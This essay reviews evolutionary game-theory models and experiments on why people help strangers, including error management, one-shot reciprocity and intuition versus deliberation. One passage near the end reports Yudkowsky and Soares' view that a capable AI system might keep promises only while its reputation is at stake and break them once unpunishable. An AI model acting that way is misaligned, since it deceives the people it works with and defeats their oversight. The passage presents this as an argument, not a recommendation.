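In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) worked out how strong such a want should be. They argue that people would take too long to learn how particular nutrients affect births for the knowledge to be useful. Inheriting the knowledge is no easier, because building an understanding of vitamin A into an animal's brain would take a vast number of coordinated changes, whereas mutation can readily make the animal like carrots a little more.

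In their model, an individual decides whether to take an action that may raise or lower the chance of reproductive success. It uses noisy evidence to form an estimate, d, of the change in that chance. It values success at 1 and the action itself at y, so it acts when y + d is above zero. Selection favours the y that makes the individual indifferent exactly when the action does not change the chance of success on average.

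An invented example applies the model to a parent deciding whether to get up for a crying child. When the parent estimates the effect of getting up at d, the true effect averages 0.1 + 0.5d. A parent who thinks getting up would do slight harm, with d at −0.1, is usually mistaken, because the true average is +0.05. The best value of y is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the parent stays in bed only when the estimate is below −0.2. If the evidence were poorer, so that the true effect averaged 0.1 + 0.1d, the best y would be 1. The parent would then always get up, because a difference between two probabilities is never below −1. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example of this extreme. People can stop themselves from blinking for a few seconds but not much longer, plausibly because they almost never have good evidence that they should.

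If the parent's estimates were correct, the best y would be zero. Samuelson and Swinkels show that agents who fully understood causes and probabilities would do best if their only desire were to have as many descendants as possible. But someone who cared only about his own comfort wouldn't have even this desire, and could know exactly what a baby needed and still leave it hungry. Better knowledge can therefore replace the desire to feed a child only in someone who already wants descendants.

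The same theory explains why some desires are stronger when their object is close by. People planning a hunt may have good evidence about its dangers, but they have poor evidence about whether a famine is coming. Selection can therefore favour making it unpleasant to leave a steak uneaten, without making people equally keen to hunt for one. A baby's cry may work similarly. If ignoring it is distressing, a nearby parent will respond despite some doubts, without being equally anxious all day. This distress resembles the feeling that moves Stich's hedonist, so the theory supports built-in motives without showing that they are altruistic.

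### A fixed drive against a calculator

A fixed desire to help can do better than judging each case, as an invented example shows. One parent always helps. Another helps only when it judges that helping will do good, and it is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose helping gains 4 in 95% of cases and loses 1 in the rest. The parent that always helps gains 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 1 = 3.75 on average. The parent that judges each case gains 0.95 × 0.9 × 4 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 1, or about 3.42, before subtracting anything for the time and effort of judging.

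| Effect of helping | Fixed drive | Calculator, wrong 10% of the time | Drive is better if errors exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 4 in 95% of cases, loses 1 in 5% | 3.75 | 3.42 | 1.3% |
| Gains 4 in 95% of cases, loses 40 in 5% | 1.80 | 3.22 | 34% |
| Gains 4 in 50% of cases, loses 4 in 50% | 0 | 1.60 | 50% |

In general, let helping gain G with probability g and otherwise lose L. If the calculator is wrong with probability e and pays k to think about each case, the drive is better when

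egG + k > (1 − e)(1 − g)L.

The left side is what the calculator loses by mistakenly refusing to help and by spending effort on thinking. The right side is the loss it avoids by correctly refusing. The drive therefore does best when helping is nearly always right and the occasional mistake does little harm. Judging each case is worth some errors and effort when helping is often harmful or, on rare occasions, disastrous.

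The calculator loses in the first row partly because it trusts its own judgement too much. If it knew that helping was right in 95% of cases, it would realise that helping was still right about two times in three when it judged otherwise. It would then always help, and would earn 3.75 too. The drive makes up for not knowing how often helping is right, the kind of knowledge Samuelson and Swinkels think people can't acquire in time.

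Schulz's point about efficiency still applies to calculators with this knowledge. Even one that never made a mistake would earn only 3.80 in the first row, so it would do worse than the drive if it lost more than 0.05 per case by thinking. With a crying baby, the loss might be a few minutes' delay. In the third row, the calculator that is wrong 10% of the time could lose up to 1.60 per case by thinking and still do at least as well as the drive.

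### Whether the argument extends beyond kin

In her *Review of Unto Others*, Susan Blackmore regrets that Sober and Wilson relied mainly on parental care, which seems to her the least peculiar kind of human caring and the easiest for ordinary evolutionary theory to explain. A theory of why parents want to feed their babies may not explain why someone would want to paint a neighbour's kitchen.

Alexander accepted real concern only between close relatives. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he explained help outside the family by what comes back to the helper, either from the person helped or from others who hear about it. A parent's genes can benefit even if the child never repays anything, so selection can favour a parent who doesn't think about repayment. But someone who gave as little thought to repayment from unrelated people would keep helping those who gave nothing back.

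The models above support part of this argument. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that a trait's success doesn't depend on how common it is. This is reasonable for feeding babies, since milk doesn't become less nourishing when more parents want to provide it. Among unrelated people, however, taking help and returning nothing becomes more advantageous when the drive to help is common.

In the earlier exchange of single favours between strangers, helping first gains 2 if the partner returns the favour and loses 1 if not. A fixed drive to help does better than a calculator that is wrong 10% of the time only if more than 82% of partners return favours. But exploiters do better than honest partners when nobody can tell them apart, so the share of honest partners can fall below 82%. If it falls below a third, the drive loses more than it gains. Parental drives are not completely safe from exploitation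 either, since cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests.

Binmore's suggestion that concern for others began among relatives offers a partial way around Alexander's argument. If half the people in a camp were full siblings of the helper and the rest were unrelated, their average relatedness would be 1/4. Setting aside competition between relatives, selection could then favour a drive to help anyone in the camp, but only when the benefit to the recipient was more than four times the loss to the helper. Such a drive might persist after people began living among strangers, though they would make only fairly small sacrifices.

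Alexander's argument is also much weaker against a built-in desire to help that ends when the other person does not help in return, because someone who never helps can exploit it only once.

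## Meeting a stranger who may never be seen again

In the usual donation game, someone who helps a stranger and gets nothing back loses 1. Turning away a stranger who would have become a regular partner can mean a far larger loss, and people often have to choose without knowing which mistake they are risking. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, imagine a tired traveller at an airport who refuses to share a cab with a man in khakis when cabs are scarce. At a job interview the next day, the traveller finds that the man chairs the department. The traveller had reasonably assumed they would never meet again, but would have lost little by sharing the cab even if that had been true.

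### Agents that evolved under uncertainty

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated this problem with populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation the agents formed random pairs. Some pairs played the donation game once, and the others had a fixed chance of playing another round after each one. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, and agents that chose to defect defected in every round. Agents with higher payoffs tended to leave more offspring.

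No agent knew whether its game would be repeated. It saw only a number, the cue, which stood for anything about the partner or situation that might hint at whether they would meet again, such as a familiar accent or a long distance from home. Cues were higher on average in repeated games, but the cues for the two kinds of game overlapped, so some mistakes were unavoidable.

In one set of simulations, the agents used Bayes' rule to combine the cue with the known share of one-shot games, and then believed they were in whichever kind of game was more likely. Selection could change only how often they cooperated under each belief. As standard theory recommends, agents in the first generation almost always cooperated if they believed the game would be repeated and almost never did if they believed it was one-shot.

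With b = 3, c = 1 and half the pairs in repeated games, agents who believed a game was one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. Even so, later generations evolved to cooperate in 87% of the games they believed were one-shot when repeated games averaged five rounds, and in 96% when they averaged ten. When clearer cues cut the error rate to 7%, agents in the ten-round version still cooperated in 47% of such games.

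In the other set, Delton and colleagues fixed the motive and let the belief evolve. Agents always defected if they believed the game was one-shot and always cooperated if they believed it would be repeated. Each agent inherited a threshold that the cue had to exceed before it believed the game would be repeated, and selection lowered this threshold. In an example with the same payoffs, agents came to cooperate in about 60% of the games that really were one-shot and defect in only 1% of the repeated ones.

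An observer would see generosity towards strangers in both sets of simulations. The agents with evolving motives helped partners they expected never to meet again, as a person with a built-in motivation would, while the agents with evolving beliefs helped only partners they expected to meet again, which they expected too readily. A self-interested person who was too ready to expect another meeting would also be generous to strangers, so the simulations don't show whether people who are kind to strangers care about them. Delton and colleagues think selection probably shaped both motives and beliefs. They doubt that asking people would settle the matter, because someone can sincerely say he believes an encounter is anonymous while his behaviour depends on an assessment he can't put into words.

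The results held across a wide range of conditions. Delton and colleagues ran each set of simulations 3,000 times, varying the benefit of cooperation, the length of repeated games, the share of one-shot games and the quality of the cues. In the simulations with evolving motives, the chance of another round explained about a third of the variation in one-shot cooperation, while the quality of the cues explained only about 1%. The researchers then made 5% of attempts to cooperate fail and replaced tit-for-tat with the less forgiving grim trigger. Agents still evolved to cooperate in one-shot games, though much less when 90% of encounters were one-shot. Delton and colleagues believe even a 10% share of one-shot encounters is probably far too high for the small bands in which human ancestors lived.

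### The sum that the agents did not do

Let q be the chance that a game is repeated, and n the average number of rounds if it is. Against a partner who opens with tit-for-tat, cooperating is worth 2 in a one-shot game and 2n in a repeated one. Defecting is worth 3 in either, because the partner never helps again. Cooperating is therefore better when 2(1 − q) + 2nq > 3, or in general when

q > c / [(b − c)(n − 1)].

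This requires a chance of repetition above 1/18 (5.6%) for games that average ten rounds, and above 1/8 (12.5%) for games that average five. Hume's farmer faced the same 1/18 threshold at δ = 0.9, though he was unsure about his partner rather than the length of the game.

Delton and colleagues' analytic model allows for partners who may not cooperate. If m is the probability that the partner cooperates when the game is repeated, their equation reduces to the condition above with qm in place of q. In the first generation, agents correctly recognised 84% of repeated games and cooperated in almost all of those, so with q at 16%, qm was about 13.4%. This is just above the 12.5% needed in five-round games. As more agents cooperated despite believing that a game was one-shot, m rose and cooperating became more worthwhile.

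The agents' error rates of 16% and 7% both exceed the relevant thresholds. A self-interested reasoner who knew only how often the belief "this is one-shot" was wrong would therefore cooperate in all three cases. The simulated agents had calculated this probability but reduced it to a yes-or-no belief before acting, and their evolved willingness to cooperate made up for the lost information.

A better calculator would keep the exact probability for each cue and defect only when that probability fell below the threshold. The table compares the average payoffs of three policies, assuming that half of the games are repeated and that the partner always opens with tit-for-tat.

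| Average rounds, and how often a one-shot belief is wrong | Acts on the belief | Always plays tit-for-tat | Uses the exact probability | Evolved cooperation on a one-shot belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds, 16% | 5.87 | 6.00 | 6.17 | 87% |
| 10 rounds, 16% | 10.07 | 11.00 | 11.10 | 96% |
| 10 rounds, 7% | 10.90 | 11.00 | 11.29 | 47% |

Always helping first beats acting on the belief in every row, and the agents cooperated most where its advantage was largest. The 47% figure is probably low because selection was weak when the advantage was only 0.10 per encounter.

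Using the exact probability is better still, but by no more than 0.29, so an agent that lost more than this by calculating would do better to help everyone at first. In the middle row, an agent using the exact probability would help in 66% of one-shot games and refuse in 0.8% of repeated ones. The agents with evolved thresholds came close to these rates, at about 60% and 1%, without calculating any probabilities.

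### Partners who forgive a bad start

These calculations all assume that a stranger who is turned away once never helps again. McNally and Tanner objected in 2011 that real partners can forgive and that people who defect at first can make amends. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accepted that a player who defects at first but may cooperate later would have less to lose by defecting, but argued that this would weaken selection for one-shot generosity without reversing it. They also objected that such a player could not represent human behaviour, because people are generous at the first meeting. But the model is supposed to establish whether selection favours that generosity, and leaving out a less generous rival makes generosity more likely to win.

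The first part of the reply also fails for some of their own numbers. With δ at 0.9, someone who defects once on a tit-for-tat player and then makes amends earns 18.3 in a repeated game, compared with 20 for cooperating throughout. Mistaking a repeated game for a one-shot one then lowers the player's payoff by 1.7, compared with 17 if the defector could never make amends. Helping at first is worthwhile only if the chance of repetition exceeds 1/2.7, or 37%. If that chance were 16%, selection would favour defecting first and making amends if the stranger turned up again.

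Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, tested the objection by rebuilding the simulation with evolving thresholds. With the original two strategies, he found the same generosity as before. One-shot cooperation became less common when he replaced the permanent defector with DIMAS, a strategy that defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. For players with no cue at all, Zefferman showed that δ times the chance of repetition must exceed c/b to keep DIMAS from displacing tit-for-tat. This gives the 37% above. The condition held for 160 of the 250 combinations of benefit, length and share of one-shot games that he examined.

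In another version, the strategy that defected first cooperated from the second round on, but stopped permanently if the partner retaliated. Zefferman also let 5% of the agents who would have played tit-for-tat retaliate only after two defections in a row. One-shot cooperation almost disappeared under all 750 combinations of conditions, and agents evolved to defect in the first round even when the cue strongly suggested that the game would be repeated.

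Once forgiving players have replaced tit-for-tat, opening with a defection gains a player 1 whoever the partner is, even if both players know that they will meet again. At δ = 0.9, a player who defects once on a forgiving partner gets 3, followed by cooperation worth 18, for a total of 21, while helping from the start is worth 20. If the partner also defects once before cooperating, starting with defection is worth 18 and starting with help is worth 17.

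Delton and Krasnow replied that their own model implied this. If defecting first is best even in a relationship that is certain to last, mistaking that relationship for a one-shot encounter does no harm, so selection would not act against the mistake. They denied claiming that repetition always leads to one-shot generosity. They aimed to add uncertainty to a model of a species that already practised reciprocity, and they pointed out that leading advocates of cultural explanations also assume such reciprocity already existed.

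Their defence is sound, but it narrows the claim. Uncertainty about the future favours generosity to strangers only if a bad start does lasting damage, and the model cannot be used to determine how forgiving ancestral partners were. *Why humans might help strangers* also attributes the original result to tit-for-tat being unforgiving. In terms of payoffs, a person whose neighbours readily accept apologies has less reason to be kind at a first meeting.

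Repeated games have many equilibria, so groups with different histories can settle on different customs. Zefferman instead concluded from this variety that people would do better by learning their own group's customs than by following an inherited rule to help strangers. He also argued that more cooperative groups would tend to win when groups competed. Like Binmore, he therefore explains generosity in a one-shot game as obedience to a social norm.

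Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, questioned both how to interpret the behaviour and how reliably it evolves. "Error management" is the idea that selection makes people prefer less harmful mistakes to more harmful ones, which some researchers describe as a bias. Zimmermann and Efferson found that when a model specifies the agents' psychology in enough detail for selection to have a definite result, the behaviour that evolves matches an unbiased rational benchmark. The expected-value calculation supports this finding, because helping a stranger whom one will probably never see again can be correct even for someone who cares only about himself.

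Zimmermann and Efferson called the behaviour "fragile" because it depends on rigid agents. In the original model, an agent that starts by defecting cannot change course when it learns that the relationship will continue. When they let agents respond to such information, one-shot cooperation no longer evolved reliably. For example, a traveller who refuses to share a cab with a stranger might still offer him a lift the next morning if the stranger turns out to live next door. The traveller in the original example loses the job because he learns too late to make amends.

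The two sides also disagree about experiments in which people gave more when a cue suggested that others were watching, even though the cue didn't affect their payoffs. Delton and colleagues cite the effect of stylised pictures of eyes as evidence for their account, since eyes would have been a reliable sign of being observed in the past. Zimmermann and Efferson think such results fit poorly with that account. A person could weigh cues in a way that was correct in ancestral conditions and still misread a picture in a laboratory, so these experiments alone aren't enough to settle the disagreement.

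### Whether repetition alone supports cooperation

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) later questioned Delton and Krasnow's assumption. They simulated a game in which each player can give any part of an endowment to the other, and the gift doubles in value. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for how much to give in return for any amount received. When they allowed only strategies that always matched, always exceeded or always fell short of the partner's last gift, cooperation evolved and persisted under a wide range of conditions.

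Cooperation never persisted once Efferson and colleagues also allowed what they call ambiguous reciprocity. An ambiguous reciprocator with an endowment of 10 might return 4 after receiving 2, but only 8 after receiving 10. This strategy can invade a cooperative population and leave it open to less cooperative strategies, although the researchers don't expect to find many people who follow it.

Players who open with large gifts and try to return more than they receive take over first. Their gifts soon reach the maximum, where a strong tendency to return more produces the same gifts as a weak one. Selection then hardly affects the strength of this tendency, and it drifts by chance. Some populations drift to a point where ambiguous reciprocators can invade, and players who always return a little less than they receive then displace them. Gifts shrink until almost no cooperation is left. Raising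 the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, and cooperation still collapsed when gifts quadrupled in value.

Competition between groups didn't reliably produce cooperation by itself, but when combined with repeated interactions within groups, the two reinforced each other. Players often evolved to start generously and reciprocate cooperatively with members of their own group, while giving little to outsiders and returning less than they received. Participants in a one-shot experiment in Papua New Guinea behaved this way.

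These simulations weaken the case that repetition alone explains why people became reciprocators. For someone who already lives among reciprocators, though, a 16% chance of ten rounds is still worth the risk if a bad start would end the relationship. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that much about ancestral groups may never be known, so they varied migration, competition and other conditions. In their explanation, a stranger's group also matters more than in the 2011 model. If they are right, people should treat members of their own group generously at a first meeting, but not outsiders, even when the chance of meeting again is the same.

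### The chance of being caught

Delton and colleagues note that uncertainty also affects people who think they can cheat unseen. Suppose someone can gain 1 by secretly letting down a partner, but will lose nine more rounds of cooperation, worth 18 in total, if the partner finds out. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 1/18. If two other people, each worth 20 to him as partners, would also hear about it and stop dealing with him, the loss rises to 58 and the chance must be below 1/58.

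If the chance of discovery is 10%, someone who treats it as zero and cheats loses 0.8 on average, even if only one relationship is at stake. A self-interested reasoner who takes the 10% into account stays honest without needing a conscience. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why people nevertheless have a feeling that holds them back when they don't expect to be caught. Sociopaths also understand what being caught means and try to avoid it.

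Yudkowsky tentatively answered that people underestimate the danger because they can't foresee every way evidence might reach others. Suppose the person above puts the chance of discovery at 3% when it is really 10%. He would expect to gain 0.46 by cheating, when in fact his expected loss is 0.8. More careful arithmetic won't help, because the error is in the probability he starts with. A dislike of cheating would stop him if it outweighed the 0.46 he expects to gain.

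But selection could have corrected the estimate instead, which seems simpler than adding a conscience. Yudkowsky replied that mutations probably produce feelings more easily than knowledge. People fear snakes, for example, but aren't born knowing that snakes are more dangerous than they look. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly argue that a taste for carrots evolves more easily than an understanding of vitamin A. A general tendency to overestimate danger would also make people hesitate when they had to hunt or fight.

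However, a dislike of fixed strength may not prevent cheating when the stakes are higher. If the gains and losses in the example were ten times as large, the same person would expect to gain 4.6 by cheating, and a dislike worth 0.5 would no longer stop him, although he would actually lose 8 on average. The feeling would have to grow with the stakes or rule out cheating altogether. Yudkowsky described it as a sense that one must not do the thing under any circumstances.

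Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument to promises in *If Anyone Builds It*, where they ask why people keep their word after the other side has done its part and can offer nothing more. They accept the usual explanation that people want a reputation for keeping promises. But the benefits of a reputation come much later, and a tendency to keep only the promises that affect it would have been hard to evolve. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve, so people sometimes keep a promise that does nothing for them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't model how many mutations either solution would need, so their explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

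They don't think every capable reasoner would acquire a sense of honour. They expect that training would lead artificial systems to different shortcuts, and that a sufficiently capable system could serve whatever useful function honour serves for people without having the feeling. It could keep its promises while its reputation mattered and break them once nobody could punish it. Distaste for cheating therefore replaces calculation where reputation is at stake, but it also makes people honest when an accurate calculation would favour cheating.

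Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honour has limits. Not every known culture expects people to keep agreements with strangers or foreigners, and European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist them. A distaste for cheating that varies with the other person tracks reputation more closely than a general one would. This distaste is weakest towards people who are unlikely to return or retaliate, much as agents in the 2011 simulations became less generous when the cue suggested they would not meet again.

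## Quick and deliberate decisions in one-shot games

A woman has lunch at the same café every day and always leaves a tip, and the staff look after her. On holiday she also tips at a motorway restaurant that she will never visit again. With a moment's thought, she could have worked out that this tip would bring her nothing, but working this out at every meal would take time and attention. Her situation differs from that of Delton and colleagues' agents, who could never be sure whether they would meet a partner again.

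The psychologists Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, built a model in which each encounter is a repeated game with probability p and otherwise a one-shot donation game. Each agent has a single automatic response, either tit-for-tat or defection. It can also deliberate, in which case it learns for certain which game it is in and can choose its response accordingly. Deliberating reduces the agent's payoff by an amount that is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. This amount changes from one encounter to the next, since people are sometimes rushed or distracted. Each agent inherits a limit on how large a reduction it will accept.

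### How much it is worth to find out

Take an agent that cooperates automatically. If the game turns out to be repeated, deliberating only confirms that it should cooperate, so the agent gains nothing. If the game turns out to be one-shot, the agent defects and saves c. Deliberating is therefore worth

(1 − p)c

on average, and the agent should deliberate whenever the price is lower than this. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, give the same limit when they restate the model. With p = 0.7 and c = 1, it is 0.3. The agent then deliberates in 30% of encounters, at an average price of 0.15, and the option of deliberating adds 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.15) = 0.045 to its payoff per encounter.

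| Share of repeated games (p) | Most the agent will pay to deliberate | One-shot games in which it cooperates | Repeated games in which it cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 100% |

The agent cooperates more often in one-shot games when they are rarer, because it has less reason to check whether a game is one-shot. If thinking took no effort, it would defect in every one-shot game.

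Cooperating automatically is a better habit than defecting automatically only if enough games are repeated. In the model, the payoff from a repeated game is the average per round, so two tit-for-tat players get b − c each, and both players get 0 if either always defects. Among partners who cooperate automatically, a player who does the same gains b − c in repeated games and loses c in one-shot games, compared with defecting automatically. If p is the probability that a game is repeated, automatic cooperation is better when p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/b, or p > 1/3 for the usual payoffs.

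Automatic defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of p. To decide whether selection favours automatic defection or automatic cooperation, Bear and colleagues ask which would earn more in a population split evenly between them. With b = 4 and c = 1, automatic cooperation earns more when p exceeds about 0.3. With b = 3, the threshold is about 0.41.

### Why deliberation only lowers cooperation

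An automatic cooperator switches to defection only when it discovers that a game is one-shot, so deliberation can only make it less cooperative. An automatic defector could in principle use deliberation to identify repeated games and cooperate in them. But this helps only if its partner also cooperates, and a partner of the same type does so only if it has also deliberated.

Suppose p is 0.3, b = 3 and c = 1, and the partner deliberates half the time. Deliberating gains the agent 2 if the game is repeated and the partner has also deliberated, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3 on average. The agent therefore deliberates in only 30% of encounters. Deliberating against such an agent is worth only 0.18, so both agents deliberate less and less until neither does. This decline doesn't occur when p is above one half, but automatic cooperators then do better because they can help a regular partner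 without deliberating.

Jagau and van Veelen (2017) showed in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation* that this result depends on how the effort deliberation takes varies. If that effort is usually close to a typical value, selection can also favour agents that defect automatically and use deliberation to cooperate when cooperating benefits them.

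An invented example shows why. Suppose p is still 0.3, but deliberating reduces an agent's payoff by 0.25 in 95% of encounters and by 2 in the rest. If partners deliberate whenever the reduction is 0.25, deliberating gains the agent 0.3 × 0.95 × 2 = 0.57 before the reduction. This is well above 0.25, so the agent also deliberates in those encounters, and the decline never starts. When the reduction is 2, the agent uses its automatic response. Defecting is the better response, because cooperating would gain 0.57 on average from repeated games and lose 0.7 from one-shot games. Deliberation therefore makes agents in this population more cooperative.

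When Jagau presented the work at a PhD seminar in Amsterdam in 2016, he described two other changes to the model. If players can alter their behaviour during a repeated game, some equilibria involve no deliberation, because players wait to see whether the partner comes back. If players can see whether a partner deliberates, they may also have strategic reasons not to deliberate, as in *Cooperate without Looking*.

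Bear and colleagues found another exception by letting the automatic response depend on cues such as a partner's accent. An agent may then automatically cooperate with people who seem likely to return and defect against those who don't. If the cue is misleading, deliberation can reveal that a stranger with an unfamiliar accent is a new neighbour and therefore worth helping. But deliberation raises cooperation only where cooperating can benefit the agent. In every version they studied, deliberation either lowered cooperation in one-shot games or left it unchanged.

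### Whether altruists could survive in the model

In their letter *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Myrseth and Wollbrant objected that the original model leaves no room for people who care about others. An altruist who found out that a game was one-shot would still want to cooperate. Someone who defected even occasionally in such games would earn more, so altruists would die out. Yet many people seem to be altruists, and Myrseth and Wollbrant argued that a model of human cooperation must have at least one equilibrium in which altruists survive.

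Bear and Rand replied that their model explains how selection could produce the altruism their critics described. Many of the feelings behind this altruism, such as sympathy, work automatically, and under some conditions in the model, selection favours agents that cooperate in every game without deliberating.

This reply explains why someone might have a kind impulse, but the usual agent in the model drops the impulse as soon as it learns that kindness won't benefit it. Someone with real concern for others, such as the agent with a = 1/2 in the opening section, would help even knowing that the game was one-shot. Myrseth and Wollbrant are right that selection works against such a person in the basic model, but the disadvantage can be small. At p = 0.7, someone who always cooperates and never deliberates gets a payoff only 0.045 lower per encounter than the agent in the table, because avoiding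 deliberation makes up for most of the payoff lost through the extra cooperation.

Two of the model's extensions can remove even this disadvantage. In one, by Bear and colleagues, agents who deliberate sometimes misidentify the game. If they do so 10% of the time, then at p = 0.7 and b = 3 deliberation saves an agent 1 unit in 27% of encounters and loses it 2 units in about 7%, when the agent mistakenly defects on a regular partner. The average benefit of deliberating is then about 0.13 units per encounter instead of 0.3. Once more than about 82% of games are repeated, deliberating has no benefit, and an agent that always cooperates without thinking does best.

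The other extension, *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018), simulated 100 agents that played only with their neighbours in a network and copied successful neighbours. Neighbours therefore came to resemble each other, so an agent that defected in one-shot games tended to meet others that did the same. When agents had fewer than b/c neighbours, selection favoured cooperation for every value of p. Agents with few neighbours were also more likely to cooperate in games that they had identified as one-shot. An altruist would behave this way, though the simulation specifies only behaviour, not motives.

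### Experiments with a time limit

If people resemble the agent in the table, those who have less time to think should be more generous in one-shot games. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012), published four years before the model, reported ten studies that seemed to show this. People who decided faster gave more. Fast deciders may differ from slow ones in other ways, so the researchers also randomly assigned people to decide quickly or slowly.

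In one of these experiments, 211 students in the Boston area played an anonymous game in groups of four. Each received $4 and could put any part of it into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group. Each dollar contributed therefore cost the contributor 50 cents and gave the other three a total of $1.50, the same one-to-three ratio as in the usual donation game. Some students had to decide within ten seconds, and the others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among those who kept to these limits, the hurried students contributed 15.31 percentage points more of their money.

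Rand's explanation, the social heuristics hypothesis, is that people learn habits that usually benefit them in daily life and bring them into the laboratory, where deliberation can override them. Rand (2016) tested this in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies with 17,647 participants. The experimenters had hurried people, distracted them with a second task or told them to trust their intuition. In games where cooperating could never benefit the player, people who relied more on intuition cooperated 17.3% more. In games where it could, Rand found no significant difference. Both results match the model, in which deliberation lowers cooperation only in one-shot games.

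### The 2017 replication

The psychologists Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen then organised a replication of the Boston experiment by 21 research teams, who registered their methods in advance (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017, *Registered Replication Report*). When the analysis included only participants who had kept to the time limits, as the original analysis had, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more than the group that had to wait. But about 66% of the hurried group had missed the deadline, and when the analysis included everyone, the hurried group contributed 0.37 points less. Including everyone in the analysis of the original experiment reduced its difference from 15.31 points to 8.6.

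Excluding people who missed the deadline can create a difference between the groups even if hurrying changes nobody's decision. Suppose half the people in each group always contribute everything and the other half nothing. If 41% of the contributors meet the deadline and only 27% of the others do, about a third of the hurried group remains in the analysis, and 60% of them are contributors. In the waiting group, where almost everyone complies, contributors still make up 50%. The hurried group then appears 10 percentage points more generous. Contributors might answer sooner because they understood the instructions faster or had less doubt about what to do. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that their results were consistent with this kind of selection and with no causal effect of time pressure.

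Mosleh and Rand object that an experiment in which two-thirds of people ignore the deadline is a poor test of deadlines. This is fair, because an analysis that includes everyone will understate the effect on those who hurried. If hurrying made the third who complied 10 points more generous and did nothing to the rest, the overall difference would be about 3.4 points. The replication therefore gives better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Mosleh and Rand also cite a later preregistered experiment that solved the problem of missed deadlines and found more cooperation under time pressure than after a delay.

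### Larger reviews and conflicting experiments

Rand extended his meta-analysis to 91 experiments in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019). Kvarven, Myrseth, Wollbrant and colleagues combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020). They found that relying on intuition raised cooperation overall, but by much less than earlier meta-analyses had reported. They could detect no effect after excluding six experiments that had told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason.

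Those six experiments are hard to interpret because telling people to follow their emotions may not only reduce deliberation but also bring sympathy to mind or suggest that the experimenter hopes for generosity. A deadline is less likely to suggest what the experimenter wants, so the weak results for time pressure count against the hypothesis more than the strong results for emotion support it.

Some experiments found the opposite effect. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), extreme time pressure and mental fatigue made people more selfish, and in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021), people cooperated less when a second task occupied their attention. The 2016 article suggests that people need a moment to recognise that an unfamiliar game resembles a situation in which they usually cooperate. With less time they would act selfishly,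 and with much more they might notice that cooperating earns them less, so generosity would be highest in between. This could reconcile the findings, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test unless researchers can predict where the peak lies.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Mosleh and Rand cite a field experiment on helping, and an analysis of interviews with people who had risked their lives to save strangers, as signs that helping is intuitive. But interviews with rescuers can't show how bystanders decided not to help, and the bystanders may have decided just as quickly. In *Giving is a question of time*, Lohse, Goeschl and Diederich asked more than 3,400 members of the public to contribute to a real public good. Contributors took 40% longer to decide, on average, than non-contributors.

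Decision times are an unreliable guide to how people decide. Someone who strongly prefers one option may choose it quickly after weighing both, while someone who is torn takes longer even if both impulses are automatic. In *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, Gallotti and Grujić (2019) warn that comparing average times can mislead for similar reasons. They instead used a model in which a person gradually accumulates support for one option or the other until there is enough to act on. This model can separate an initial leaning towards cooperation from the effect of deliberation.

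### What the speed of a choice says about motives

Even a large, reliable effect of time pressure would not show that people care about one another. The woman at the motorway restaurant may tip because she wants the waiter to be better off, or because she has tipped after every meal for twenty years. If quick choices are learned habits, people who live among cheats should learn to defect automatically, as *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* predicts. A person could have learned either habit, cooperating or defecting, only because it benefited her.

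A null effect doesn't show that people lack a built-in motive either. An agent with a = 1/2 prefers to cooperate in a one-shot donation game, and more time to think won't change this. Hurrying people would make no difference if everyone were like that agent, or if everyone were an unwavering egoist. The average could also stay the same if time pressure made some people kinder and others more selfish.

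The null results do count against the narrower claim that people are generous in one-shot games mainly because they haven't stopped to think. If that were true, participants who had to wait should have contributed much less than those who had to hurry, but in the replication the two groups contributed about the same. However, ten seconds may be too short to work out which choice earns the most, and participants made to wait don't have to spend the time thinking about it. Bear and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants deliberate and wrongly conclude that cooperating would earn them the most, so these participants contribute out of self-interest.

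People may also think about something other than their own payoff. *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm* (2020) distinguishes rational deliberation, in which a player works out how to earn the most, from empathic deliberation, in which the player considers how the other person feels. The article cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues in which people cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma after the researchers encouraged them to feel empathy. Someone who decides slowly may therefore give more if they spend the time imagining the other player's disappointment.

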